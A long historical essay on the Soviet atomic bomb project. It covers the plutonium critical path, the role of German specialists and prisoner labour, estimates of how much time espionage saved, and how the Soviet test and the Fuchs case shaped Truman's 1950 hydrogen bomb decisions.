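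| Designers solve the last problems of the bomb design | by January 1949 |
| Production reactor stands idle for major repairs | January to late March 1949 |
| Separation plant delivers its first product | February 1949 |
| Metal plant finishes the plutonium core | early August 1949 |
| Test | 29 August 1949 |

Kurchatov chose a type of reactor that consists of a large stack of graphite with uranium inside it. The graphite slows the neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Both materials have to be extremely pure. Boron, for example, absorbs neutrons so readily that the specification for the graphite allowed no more than five parts per million. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to replace all its equipment to make graphite this pure. In November 1946, a month before the experimental reactor started, chemists found nearly a hundred times the permitted amount of boron in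 the uranium blocks. Investigators blamed a batch of faulty graphite from the moulds used to cast the metal, but a German chemist at the plant thought the oxide had picked up boric acid from the floor of a shed in Germany.

Kurchatov began each step before the previous one had succeeded. Engineers started designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before the experimental reactor ran, and builders were at work that year on the plutonium complex in the Urals, later known as Chelyabinsk-40. The production reactor started up eighteen months after the experimental one. The Americans had taken nearly two years to get from Fermi's reactor in December 1942 to their first production reactors in late 1944.

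The Soviet project lost time after that. The production reactor reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948, but it broke down repeatedly, and in January 1949 its operators shut it down for major repairs. It did not run again until the end of March, after the deadline for the bomb had passed. The Soviet Union took fourteen months to go from its first production reactor to a test, with only that one reactor, while the Americans had taken less than a year and had three reactors running by early 1945.

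Plutonium made up only about 0.01 percent of the uranium that came out of the reactor, so a full load of 150 tons contained about 15 kilograms, enough for about two Nagasaki-type bombs. To extract it, workers at the separation plant dissolved the uranium in acid and removed the intensely radioactive fission products. Each ton of uranium required 11.6 tons of nitric acid and 2,000 tons of cooling water. Hundreds of people at the complex received high doses of radiation, and Chernyshev notes that half of them were girls and young women.

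The last plant turned the product into very pure metal. It made its first piece, weighing 8.7 grams, on 14 April 1949. By early August it had made the two hemispheres of the bomb's core.

Meanwhile, the bomb designers' laboratories had opened in the spring of 1947, and that year the whole weapons centre had only 1,285 employees. The designers set off more than 100 tons of explosives in experiments, and by July 1948 they knew how much plutonium the core would need. According to Shamberg, they had solved all the design problems by January 1949 and spent the following months testing. They finished later than the 1946 decree required, but still before the plutonium was ready.

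### The workforce

Holloway divides the 1951 total of more than 600,000 people into four groups. About 200,000 were in Eastern Europe, most of them mining uranium in East Germany. More than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium complex and similar places. Only the last group did what people usually think of as atomic work. Chernyshev counts only 63,208 people for the same year, of whom 5,863 had a higher education. He must be using a narrower definition, presumably one that leaves out the miners and builders.

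Beria was in charge of the prison camps as well as the bomb project, and he used prisoners for much of the labour. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, helped build the plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948. Another 7,000 prisoners helped build the gaseous diffusion plant near Sverdlovsk, largely by hand, because most of the construction machinery did not arrive until 1948 and 1949. A prisoner there who exceeded the daily quota by a set amount could count that day as three days of the sentence.

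Groves was right that the uranium shortage and the ruined economy would slow the Soviet project more than the physics would. But Gordin thinks he judged the economy by what it could do under normal conditions, and overlooked what a ruler could do by stripping factories from occupied countries and putting an impoverished population to work on a bomb.

### What the German specialists contributed

American commentators in the 1950s often credited captured Germans with Soviet successes, and Russian officials replied that the Germans had contributed very little. How much the Germans contributed to the first test depends mostly on the work of one small group of them.

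Nikolaus Riehl had been chief scientist of the Auer Company. He was born in St Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian. In May 1945 two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms invited him to Berlin for a few days of talks. He worked for the Soviet Union for the next ten years. With about a dozen other Germans, he set up uranium production in a former munitions factory at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, using equipment taken from his old company. Someone sent a vacuum oven to Siberia by mistake, and a cargo plane fetched it back.

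Riehl's group began with the methods it had used in Germany, but its first process for purifying uranium was slow. Riehl learned of a better one, which used ether, from the Russian translation of the Smyth Report, and two of his colleagues had it ready by June 1946. A Soviet scientist then suggested making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of the oxide. Riehl assumed the idea came from espionage, but other accounts trace it to experiments at a Moscow institute in 1944. After the test, Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the only German to receive that title.

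The same Moscow institute had made the first kilogram of uranium metal before Riehl arrived, so Soviet chemists could probably have managed without him. But they had to get from one kilogram to some fifty tons in about two years. Riehl had already run a plant that made the metal, and his experience must have saved them months while a shortage of it was holding up the reactor.

The plant also depended on German calcium to turn uranium compounds into metal, and this gave Western intelligence its best clue. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article Henry Lowenhaupt wrote for the CIA, describes how agents learned that a factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany was to make 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough for 60 tons of uranium. They then obtained a freight bill for three wagonloads addressed to Elektrostal. Analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large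 plutonium reactor, but the 1949 test still surprised them because plutonium production was much further along than they had suspected.

Most of the other German specialists, who numbered 200 to 300 in all, had little influence on the date. The largest groups worked at two former sanatoriums on the Black Sea, separating isotopes to enrich uranium, but the first bomb contained no enriched uranium. Max Steenbeck, who worked in one of these groups, helped develop a light centrifuge that later transformed the enrichment industry. Another group designed a plant for heavy water, an alternative to graphite in reactors. The plant opened in the Arctic in 1952, but it filled with foam and never worked properly. The Soviet authorities kept the Germans away from the design of the bomb.

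German equipment had wider uses. Oleynikov quotes a physicist who built instruments for the test and remembered that most of the electronic parts, even the wires, came from captured stocks.

### Why enriched uranium came only in 1951

Soviet builders broke ground for the gaseous diffusion plant in December 1945, some months before they started on the plutonium complex. The government wanted a uranium bomb by 1 December 1949. Enrichment fell far behind, even though Soviet engineers had more information about it than about almost any other part of the project. According to Oleynikov, spies had supplied blueprints of the American plant at Oak Ridge.

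The difficulty was making thousands of machines work together, because the gas passes through them in turn and a fault anywhere can spoil the result. The first Soviet plant had about 6,200 machines in 56 groups. When engineers started it in 1948, the compressor bearings failed because their makers had left no room for the metal to expand as it warmed. Moisture turned the uranium gas into a powder that stuck to the inside of the machines, and almost no enriched uranium reached the far end.

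Beria came to inspect the plant and gave the engineers three months. He told them to "prepare rusks", the dried bread that people took with them to prison. The engineers replaced nearly 5,000 leaking compressors and supplied the workshops with dry air. Gustav Hertz and two other German specialists also visited. Shamberg, who relies on Russian accounts, reports that the Germans marvelled at the plant but could not help. Oleynikov credits one of them, Peter Thiessen, with helping to devise a treatment that protected the metal surfaces from corrosion. Thiessen later received a Stalin Prize of the first class, so the Soviet government evidently considered his work useful.

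In November 1949 the plant produced uranium with 75 percent uranium-235, but a bomb needed more than 90 percent. Engineers took this material to a second plant, where a 6,000-ton electromagnet separated the isotopes further. That plant opened in late 1950, and the first Soviet bomb with enriched uranium exploded in 1951. Kurchatov had staked the project on plutonium in 1943, when this was a serious risk. If he had chosen enrichment instead, the first test would probably have come about two years later.

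### The critical path

A large project's critical path is the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date, so saving time on any other task does not bring that date forward. For the first Soviet test, the critical path ran from uranium ore to uranium metal, then through the production reactor and the separation plant to the finished core, which was ready only about three weeks before the explosion. Graphite was not on this path, since the method for making it was ready in August 1945, when there was hardly any uranium to use with it. The bomb design turned out not to be on it either, as it had about seven months to spare, and enrichment mattered only for later bombs.

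Stolen documents could help with some of the steps between obtaining uranium ore and running the production reactor, but they could not supply the ore, and they did not prevent the breakdowns that stopped the reactor in early 1949. In July 1943 Kurchatov listed 237 American reports that he had studied, of which 29 dealt with uranium-graphite reactors and 55 with uranium chemistry, including ways to make the pure metal. Such reports could spare his engineers some failed experiments on tasks that determined the date of the test. They also supported his early choice of plutonium, which probably mattered more.

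The description of the implosion bomb, the most famous stolen secret, helped the designers finish with seven months to spare. Without it, their work might have taken long enough to delay the test, even with the plutonium ready.

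## How much time did espionage save?

Published estimates of the time that spies such as Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviet Union range from nothing to several years. All are counterfactual, and they vary partly because some people exclude only Fuchs, others exclude four spies, and others exclude all intelligence about the American bomb. For the arms race, the useful counterfactual is one without any spies but with Hiroshima and the Smyth Report, since Stalin would have learned from both anyway.

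### The published estimates

After his arrest in 1950, Fuchs gave one of the earliest estimates of how much time espionage saved. That November Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave another to an American magazine, and the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported it in New Zealand. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published its own estimate in April 1951. More appeared after the Soviet Union collapsed, when historians could talk to the people who had built the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists repeated one in 1994.

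| Date | Who | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Fuchs | "One year at least"; several years by another reading | His own judgement |
| November 1950 | Gordon Dean | One to two years | How much Fuchs knew |
| April 1951 | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | False leads avoided with the help of four people |
| 1994 | Holloway | Without intelligence, a bomb by 1951 or 1952 | "Best estimates" and the strength of Soviet physics |
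| 1994 | FAS | About two years | "Some estimates" |
| 1990s | Khariton and Smirnov | No figure | Physicists, not spies, made the bomb |
| 2009 | Gordin | Possibly none | Checking may have taken as long as the spies saved |
| 2015 | Wellerstein | No figure | Rechecking makes the value very hard to measure |
| 2017 | Haynes | No figure, but "much faster and much cheaper" | Blind alleys avoided |

Secondary accounts give Holloway's estimate of the time saved sometimes as one to two years and sometimes as two to three. They differ because his estimate is a pair of dates. The Carnegie Quarterly summarises his book as saying that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The start of 1951 is 16 months after the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the end of 1952 is 40 months after it. The midpoint is 28 months,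 so "two to three years" is the better summary. The dates look more like an expert's judgement than the result of a calculation. In 2018 Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History only that the Soviet physicists would have proceeded "more slowly" without the spies.

Dean had good reason to take Fuchs seriously. He thought only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and he said Fuchs "knew all about it". Dean could judge what Fuchs was able to pass on, but he could not see what Kurchatov had been missing. His figure also credits Fuchs alone. Hall had described the implosion bomb too, so without Fuchs Kurchatov would still have had an account of it, though from a nineteen-year-old and without confirmation from a senior scientist. The time Fuchs saved overlaps with the time Hall saved, so adding the two would count some of it twice.

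Fuchs wrote pages of memoranda, and Khariton's designers followed the bomb he described in them. Some people doubted that his knowledge had reached the designers in a usable form. About a year into his prison sentence, Time magazine pointed out that he was a theorist whose abstract and difficult subject matter was hard to pass on, even between two experts with plenty of time to talk. Weisskopf had already told the FBI that anyone receiving the information by word of mouth would have to be a highly skilled scientist, but he thought a number of pages of memoranda could give Soviet scientists an intimate knowledge of how to construct a bomb.

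The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's estimate of 18 months is less firm than it sounds. Its staff counted Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Pontecorvo, though Pontecorvo may have betrayed nothing in time to matter, and they left out Hall and Cairncross. They supported the figure by arguing that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. But the Americans had started with plenty of uranium and too little knowledge, while Kurchatov was held back more by a shortage of uranium than by a lack of knowledge. Two of the committee's main examples of saved effort, gaseous diffusion and the Canadian heavy-water reactor, contributed nothing to the first Soviet bomb.

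In Russia the question became mixed up with national pride. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, described a bitter dispute between the scientists and the intelligence services over who deserved the credit. He saw behind it a larger worry about whether Russian scientists had made a real contribution or whether their country would always have to catch up by borrowing and stealing from the West. Veterans on both sides therefore had a motive to slant their estimates. Zhang, in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, writes from a Chinese university and has less at stake. He treats foreign information as no less essential than the state's support and the scientists' own labour. That may well be fair, but even essential information may have saved little time.

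Most of the estimates fall between one and three years, and an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare also credits Fuchs and Hall with "probably a year to two years". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are of different things. Dean estimated one man's effect on Soviet work in general, while Holloway estimated the effect of all intelligence on the date of a bomb. Gordin found the same weakness in American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, which clustered around five years even though the forecasters meant different things and had reasons that sometimes contradicted each other.

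### Did the spies spare the project its detours?

Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that espionage let the Soviet Union carry out its project with a fraction of the cost, time and manpower, because the Americans had already tried all the approaches that failed.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is hard to accept. The Soviet project took somewhat longer than the American one and eventually employed several times as many people, although many were miners abroad. The Soviet Union also pursued every path, as the United States had done, Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. It did not use its information to concentrate on one method.

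Haynes could still be right about the counterfactual, because a project that took longer than the American one might have taken even longer without spies. Stolen reports could spare Soviet engineers particular mistakes within each method. The clearest case is the plutonium gun, which Los Alamos worked on for more than a year before measurements ruled it out.

Gordin is the main sceptic. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out how laboriously Soviet scientists checked and adapted what the spies sent, and he leaves open whether espionage saved any time at all. Even if it did not, he writes, it "surely saved much uncertainty".

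Confirming the stolen design probably took less time than finding one would have, so checking is unlikely to have cancelled the whole saving. Much of the Soviet checking was work that any implosion bomb project would have had to do, such as firing test charges, measuring how evenly the shock wave converged and working out how much plutonium the core needed. Without a stolen description, designers would have had to do this work for several arrangements of explosives, most of which would have failed.

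Gordin's argument about certainty is stronger. A failed first test would have used up scarce plutonium and might have endangered the people responsible. Soviet scientists used to say that Beria had drawn up a list of the punishments they would receive if the test failed. When it succeeded, he supposedly used the same list for the honours, and the men he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour. Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books that there was a real list of leading scientists to arrest. Holloway doubts this because nobody has found one, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. Scientists who feared punishment had good reason to prefer a design that had already worked twice.

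### A critical path calculation

Others argue that neither the detours nor the checking mattered much, because the supply of uranium and plutonium determined when the bomb was ready. Gordin himself thinks shortages of these materials slowed the Soviet builders most. One can accept this and still think the spies saved a good deal of time.

A plutonium bomb needs a core and a design, and the test has to wait for whichever comes later. Let P be the date when the core is ready and D the date when the design is ready. The test then takes place at max(P, D), meaning the later of the two. If P₀ and D₀ are the dates without spies, then:

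time saved = max(P₀, D₀) − max(P, D)

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this works. In every row, the project with spies has its design ready at the start of 1948 and tests as soon as its core is ready in mid-1949.

| Core ready without spies | Design ready without spies | Test without spies | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1949 | Late 1948 | Mid-1949 | None |
| Mid-1949 | Mid-1951 | Mid-1951 | Two years |
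| Mid-1950 | Late 1948 | Mid-1950 | One year |
| Mid-1950 | Mid-1951 | Mid-1951 | Two years |

If the designers could have finished by themselves in late 1948, espionage shortened their work by most of a year but did not bring the test forward, because the bomb still had to wait for plutonium. If they would have needed until mid-1951, the same stolen description brought the test forward by two years. The table also shows why the time saved on different tasks cannot be added together. Suppose that, without spies, the core would have been ready a year later and the design three and a half years later. The test would have been only two years later, because the core would have been ready before the design was finished.

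The designers finished about seven months before the core was ready, so the first seven months of design time saved by espionage did not make the test any earlier. If stolen information had cut 18 months from the design work, for example, it would have brought the test forward by 11 months.

Some of those seven months existed only because the production reactor ran badly. Holloway recalled in his 2018 interview that the engineers had to close it for a year, but according to the published dates, the long shutdown lasted less than three months. If the reactor had run well from the start, the core would have been ready sooner, the designers would have had less time to spare, and the same stolen design would have saved more time.

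The calculation also shows that Gordin's gain in certainty can save time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the core will be ready in mid-1949. Without spies, the design is equally likely to be ready in mid-1947, mid-1949 or mid-1951, so its average date is the same as the core's. Finishing the design in 1947 doesn't bring the test forward, because the plutonium won't be ready for another two years, but finishing it in 1951 delays the test by two years. The average delay is therefore a third of two years, or eight months. A stolen design that is sure to be ready in mid-1949 removes that delay, even though it arrives no earlier than the average date without spies.

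### When would the Soviet designers have finished alone?

Los Alamos took only a year from its reorganisation around implosion to the test in New Mexico. Khariton's laboratory took about 21 months, from the spring of 1947 to January 1949, even though it had a description of a working bomb from the beginning. But Los Alamos was much larger and had many of the best physicists in the West.

Without the warning that reactor-made plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, Soviet designers would probably have started with that design, and they could hardly have discovered the problem before 1947. If they had turned to implosion at the start of 1948 and needed two and a half to three years for it, they would have finished between the middle of 1950 and the start of 1951, 10 to 16 months after the actual test. The delay would have been 4 months if they had needed only two years, and 28 months if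 they had needed four.

These rough guesses could be too high. Los Alamos had some people working on implosion before it knew that the plutonium gun would fail. A Soviet designer could have had the same idea early, and Khariton might have let a small group pursue it. The physicists who had discovered spontaneous fission might also have suspected trouble with plutonium before they could measure it.

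Later Soviet bombs give some idea of what the designers could do on their own. Gordin dates the second Soviet test to 24 September 1951 and gives its yield as 38 kilotons. According to Weapons and Warfare, the improved bomb of that year weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and was twice as powerful. About two years after their first test, Soviet designers had gone well beyond the American design of 1945. They had learned a lot from building a copy of that design, and would probably have needed longer without that experience. But a first test did not require a light or especially powerful bomb, so they could have settled for something cruder.

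Enriched uranium sets a rough upper limit on the delay. Holloway says that if the Soviet Union had had it earlier, its first bomb would have been a uranium gun, which does not need implosion. The project obtained highly enriched uranium in 1951. A gun requires far more of it than an implosion bomb does (the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms), so collecting enough could have taken well into 1952. Even if Khariton's designers had failed completely at implosion, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb within about three years of August 1949. Without the stolen plans of Oak Ridge, however, the enriched uranium might have come later, which would extend this limit.

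### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the Soviet project already existed, but spies helped to start it. Without the MAUD report and the other intelligence of 1941 and 1942, Stalin might have done nothing about uranium until Hiroshima.

Stalin did receive one warning that didn't come from espionage. Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin and urged him to restart Soviet research. Peierls, in The New York Review of Books, thought it was unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. It may well not have, since Flerov had already failed to convince his colleagues and government officials.

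If the Soviet project had started from nothing in August 1945, almost three years after Stalin's order of September 1942, it would probably have been delayed by some months, and at most by about a year. Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the whole Soviet effort involved about 1,000 people or fewer, and they had hardly any uranium to work with. A project started after Hiroshima could have done part of their work on reactor design, uranium metal and graphite while waiting for uranium from the mines.

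Spies also helped Kurchatov choose plutonium, which appears to have saved about two years. But they deserve only a small part of the credit, because he based the choice largely on published articles and would have reached the same conclusion from the Smyth Report in 1945. The Soviet government also funded both the plutonium and enriched-uranium routes at once, so it never had to rely on one alone.

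Finally, the calculation treats the core and the design as separate tasks, although both drew on the resources of the same poor country. Haynes thinks the money saved mattered a great deal for this reason. If the designers had spent two years on a plutonium gun, they would have used machine tools, electronics and trained people that the reactor and the separation plant also needed, so mistakes in the design work could have delayed the plutonium too.

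### Why the American forecasts cannot measure it

The Soviet test came years before Washington expected it, and when Fuchs confessed a few months later, many Americans thought his spying explained the gap. This reasoning has some appeal because, according to Gordin, none of the leading forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Even Groves, who knew the most about it, seems not to have considered it. One could therefore treat the forecasts as dates for a Soviet project without spies, and the gap between forecast and test as the time the spies saved.

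But the size of the gap depends on which forecast one uses. Groves alone gave three different estimates in late 1945. In September he estimated seven to ten years for a project with normal peacetime priority, in October he estimated five to twenty, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty. By his November figure, the spies saved at least 11 years. Hans Bethe and the physicist Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country could have a bomb in five years, which would make the saving about two years. Measured against the CIA's forecast of September 1948, the saving is nearly four years using its probable date of mid-1953, but less than one year using its earliest date.

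By the same method, some forecasts would mean that the spies slowed the project down. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that Russia could "work out this atom science in perhaps two years". The test came 20 months later than he predicted. Kurchatov already had the stolen design when he set his own target of 1947.

The forecasters were wrong about much besides spying, above all uranium and how hard Stalin would drive his country. Most also failed to say whether they were predicting when the Soviets would know how to make a bomb, have a working reactor, test their first bomb or have a stockpile. Many who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Institutional interests also influenced the forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured an early date, while the Navy preferred a late one, perhaps because it feared the new weapons would make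 it obsolete.

American intelligence officers had very little evidence to work with, since the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. Even so, the first official estimate, dated 31 October 1946 and described in a CIA history, was fairly definite. It projected a Soviet bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile by 1956. That projection lasted for years.

The CIA's prediction of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 is an especially poor measure of what the spies contributed. The first Soviet production reactor was already running when the CIA made this prediction, so the analysts were wrong about plants that already existed. The prediction would have been just as wrong if the project had reached the same point in September 1948 without Fuchs and Hall.

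Bethe and Seitz came closest to asking the right question. They considered what motives, scientists, technology and uranium a capable country would need, and their date of 1951 matches the early end of Holloway's estimate. But they knew nothing of the Soviet mines or Stalin's orders, and their list of possible bomb builders also included Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. They had so little information that the match may have been luck.

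### The likeliest range

The evidence best supports a saving of one to two years. The design work alone accounts for roughly 10 to 16 months, if the assumptions about the plutonium gun and the time needed for implosion are about right. Without espionage, a later start and slower work on the reactor would also have delayed the plutonium, but that delay would mostly have overlapped with the delay in design. These two factors add to the total mainly because the designers would also have started later and with fewer people to spare.

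Espionage may have saved no time, but only if, without it, Khariton's designers would have recognised the problem with the plutonium gun early and taken at most seven months longer to develop implosion than they did with a description of it, and the reactor would have been finished just as quickly. That would have taken unusual luck, especially with so small a weapons centre. Espionage saved three years or more only if the project would otherwise have had bad luck, with implosion still unsolved in 1952 and the enriched uranium also late. Holloway's later date of 1952 is therefore possible but looks pessimistic about the Soviet designers, whose abilities he otherwise rates highly. Fuchs's estimate of "one year at least" may be as close as anyone's, although he knew very little about the Soviet project.

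## Did espionage start the race for the hydrogen bomb?

American work on the hydrogen bomb began before there was much for spies to steal. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller discussed the idea over lunch in early 1942. Teller spent most of the last year of the war on it. In 1949 a small group at Los Alamos was still trying to work out whether such a weapon was possible.

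The idea of a hydrogen bomb became urgent in autumn 1949, and the spies may have contributed in two ways. They had probably brought the first Soviet test forward by one to two years. Then, in early 1950, the exposure of Klaus Fuchs made Americans fear that the Soviet Union had their hydrogen bomb secrets as well. The test influenced President Truman much more than the exposure did. He announced his main decision the day before he learned about Fuchs.

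### From the Soviet test to Truman's decision

On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, the US Air Force learned that one of its weather planes, on patrol between Japan and Alaska, had picked up radioactivity slightly above the alert threshold. The detection system had produced many alerts in its first year or so, all of them false. This time further flights collected more radioactive samples, and by 7 September a laboratory had identified isotopes produced by fission. *Atomic Shield*, the U.S. Department of Energy's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, gives this account.

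A panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer concluded on 19 September that the samples were consistent with an atomic bomb exploded on 29 August. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had sided with the few experts who doubted it, and Truman was not certain either. On 23 September Truman publicly announced a nuclear explosion but avoided calling it a weapon.

Within a week, some officials were proposing the hydrogen bomb as the answer. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the United States had lost an absolute advantage and could regain one only by a "quantum jump" in weapons. On 5 October he explained this to Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the hydrogen bomb but wanted Strauss to raise the question with him quickly. On 8 October the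 Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez arrived in Washington and lobbied officials and members of Congress.

The Soviet test clearly set off the American push for a hydrogen bomb. John Manley, the secretary of the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of scientific advisers, claimed that military leaders had seen no need for such a weapon before 23 September 1949, when Truman announced the test. Oppenheimer wrote in October that Congress had been looking for "something tangible to chew on" since that date and had now found it in the hydrogen bomb.

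The General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met from 28 to 30 October. All eight members present opposed a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But the weapon would probably need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and making tritium would take up reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

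The committee's other objection was moral. A hydrogen bomb had no upper limit to its power, so nobody could confine its effects to military targets. Six members, including Oppenheimer, called it "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another physicist, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. The majority argued that even if the Soviet Union built one, American atomic bombs would be enough for a reprisal. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, disagreed. After talking to Oppenheimer, he asked an associate how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

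On 9 November three of the five commissioners also advised Truman against developing the weapon at that time, but pressure to build it was growing. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote in a 5,000-word letter to Truman that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, told Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb and the United States to have none.

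The Joint Chiefs set out their case at length on 13 January 1950. By 19 January, when Acheson wrote a memorandum on the subject, Truman thought their paper "made a lot of sense". By 27 January, two of the three commissioners who had opposed the weapon in November would no longer say where they stood.

On 31 January Acheson, Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, took a recommendation to the White House. Lilienthal still wanted the government to examine its reliance on weapons of mass destruction before going further. Truman interrupted him. A senator had mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television in November, and Truman said there was now so much excitement that he had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons",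 including the hydrogen bomb.

The order was more cautious than the headlines. It directed the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. According to a later memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the commission and the Defense Department were to decide together on the size and pace of the effort.

### Who in Washington knew about Fuchs?

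Popular histories often list Fuchs's exposure among Truman's reasons for this decision. The dates make that unlikely.

| Date in 1950 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January | Fuchs confesses to a British security officer |
| 27 January | Fuchs signs a written confession at the War Office in London |
| 31 January | Truman orders and announces work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 1 February | Truman learns about Fuchs |
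| 2 February | British police arrest Fuchs; the Atomic Energy Commission learns about him |
| 24 February | Johnson asks Truman for an "all-out program" |
| 10 March | Truman approves preparations for production |

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, gave a different account in *The Advisors* (1976). He wrote that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal already knew about Fuchs on 31 January, before Truman announced his decision. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence from the time to support this and a good deal against it. Lilienthal's diary is especially hard to reconcile with York's account. Lilienthal wrote "The roof fell in today" on 2 February, after Strauss had told him about Fuchs.

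The FBI knew earlier. A few days after the arrest, its director, J. Edgar Hoover, told a group of senators that his agents had been working on the case with the British for ten months, according to *Testimony by F.B.I.* (1950) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. That would mean the investigation began in the spring of 1949, presumably as a search for an unidentified spy. The Army's codebreakers, whose decrypted cables led to Fuchs, also knew. Someone could have privately hinted at it to Strauss or Johnson without leaving a record.

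Such a hint would probably have changed little. Truman had found the Joint Chiefs' argument convincing by 19 January, five days before Fuchs first confessed. The Defense Department and most of the Joint Committee already favoured the weapon, and Acheson was moving towards supporting it.

### The order of March 1950

When Fuchs was arrested, the commissioners agreed not to link him to the hydrogen bomb in their press release, but the newspapers did so at once, and some announced that he had given the secret away. Senator Millard Tydings, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said publicly that Fuchs would save the Soviet programme "perhaps a year or more".

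Officials also found that Fuchs's contact with American work had lasted longer than they thought. In a note dated 3 February (Truman Library, 1950), Acheson wrote that a Defense Department official had told him that Fuchs had returned to the United States as late as 1947 and held meetings at the Atomic Energy Commission, and that the FBI had not been informed.

Kenneth Nichols and Herbert Loper, two Pentagon generals who specialised in atomic weapons, assessed what Fuchs could have told Moscow. They suggested that the Soviet Union might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed. Johnson sent their analysis to the White House and on 24 February, with the Joint Chiefs' support, asked for an "all-out program". He told Truman that anything less would put the country's security at risk.

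Oppenheimer thought this alarm was misplaced. He believed Fuchs could have learned little of use about the hydrogen bomb because there had been little to learn. He told officials on 27 February that if Soviet scientists had made any progress with what Fuchs gave them, they were "marvelous indeed".

Truman sided with the Pentagon. On 10 March he secretly told the commission to prepare to produce hydrogen bomb materials in quantity, especially tritium, without waiting to find out whether the bomb would work. Galison and Bernstein conclude that the Fuchs case and a pessimistic new military assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve helped push him to this decision.

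The Fuchs scandal probably brought the order for hydrogen bomb production forward by some weeks or months, but the demand for production was older than the scandal. On 20 January, members of the Joint Committee concluded that the country should start building the plants while the tests were still under way. On 31 January, Johnson struck out a clause that would have made Truman put off any decision on production. On 10 February, the acting chairman of the commission told Congress that its plans already went beyond the needs of testing.

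The order also did little to hasten the bomb. Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report and was by then a commissioner, pointed out on 1 March that nobody had suggested a way to speed up the work. The report that Truman approved said the same about the essential tests. The order's main practical result was more capacity to make tritium, which the American design of the time required in large amounts but the design that eventually worked did not.

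Fuchs's exposure also failed to win over the people whose support Truman's programme most needed. Strauss planned to show Hans Bethe parts of the confession, hoping that Bethe would change his mind and other physicists would follow. But Bethe had written to Los Alamos on 14 February that developing the weapon was morally wrong, and he held that view until the Korean War broke out in June. At the end of January Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before going ahead with the bomb, but in March 68 percent wanted to try for one first and 23 percent did not.

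### What Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses fusion as well as fission. In fusion, light nuclei join together and release energy. The usual fuel is deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus, which is cheap and plentiful in water. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires a temperature of several hundred million degrees.

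Teller's design, later known as the classical Super, was essentially a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb to set it off. The bomb would heat the deuterium nearby until it fused, and the heat from that fusion would ignite the deuterium next to it, and so on down the cylinder. A longer cylinder would give a bigger explosion, with no obvious limit.

Fuchs knew this design well. He attended a secret conference that Teller held at Los Alamos in April 1946 to review all the wartime work on it. He had also worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a way to ignite the fuel by using radiation from the atomic bomb to compress part of it. Fuchs left for Britain later that year and had no further part in American hydrogen bomb research.

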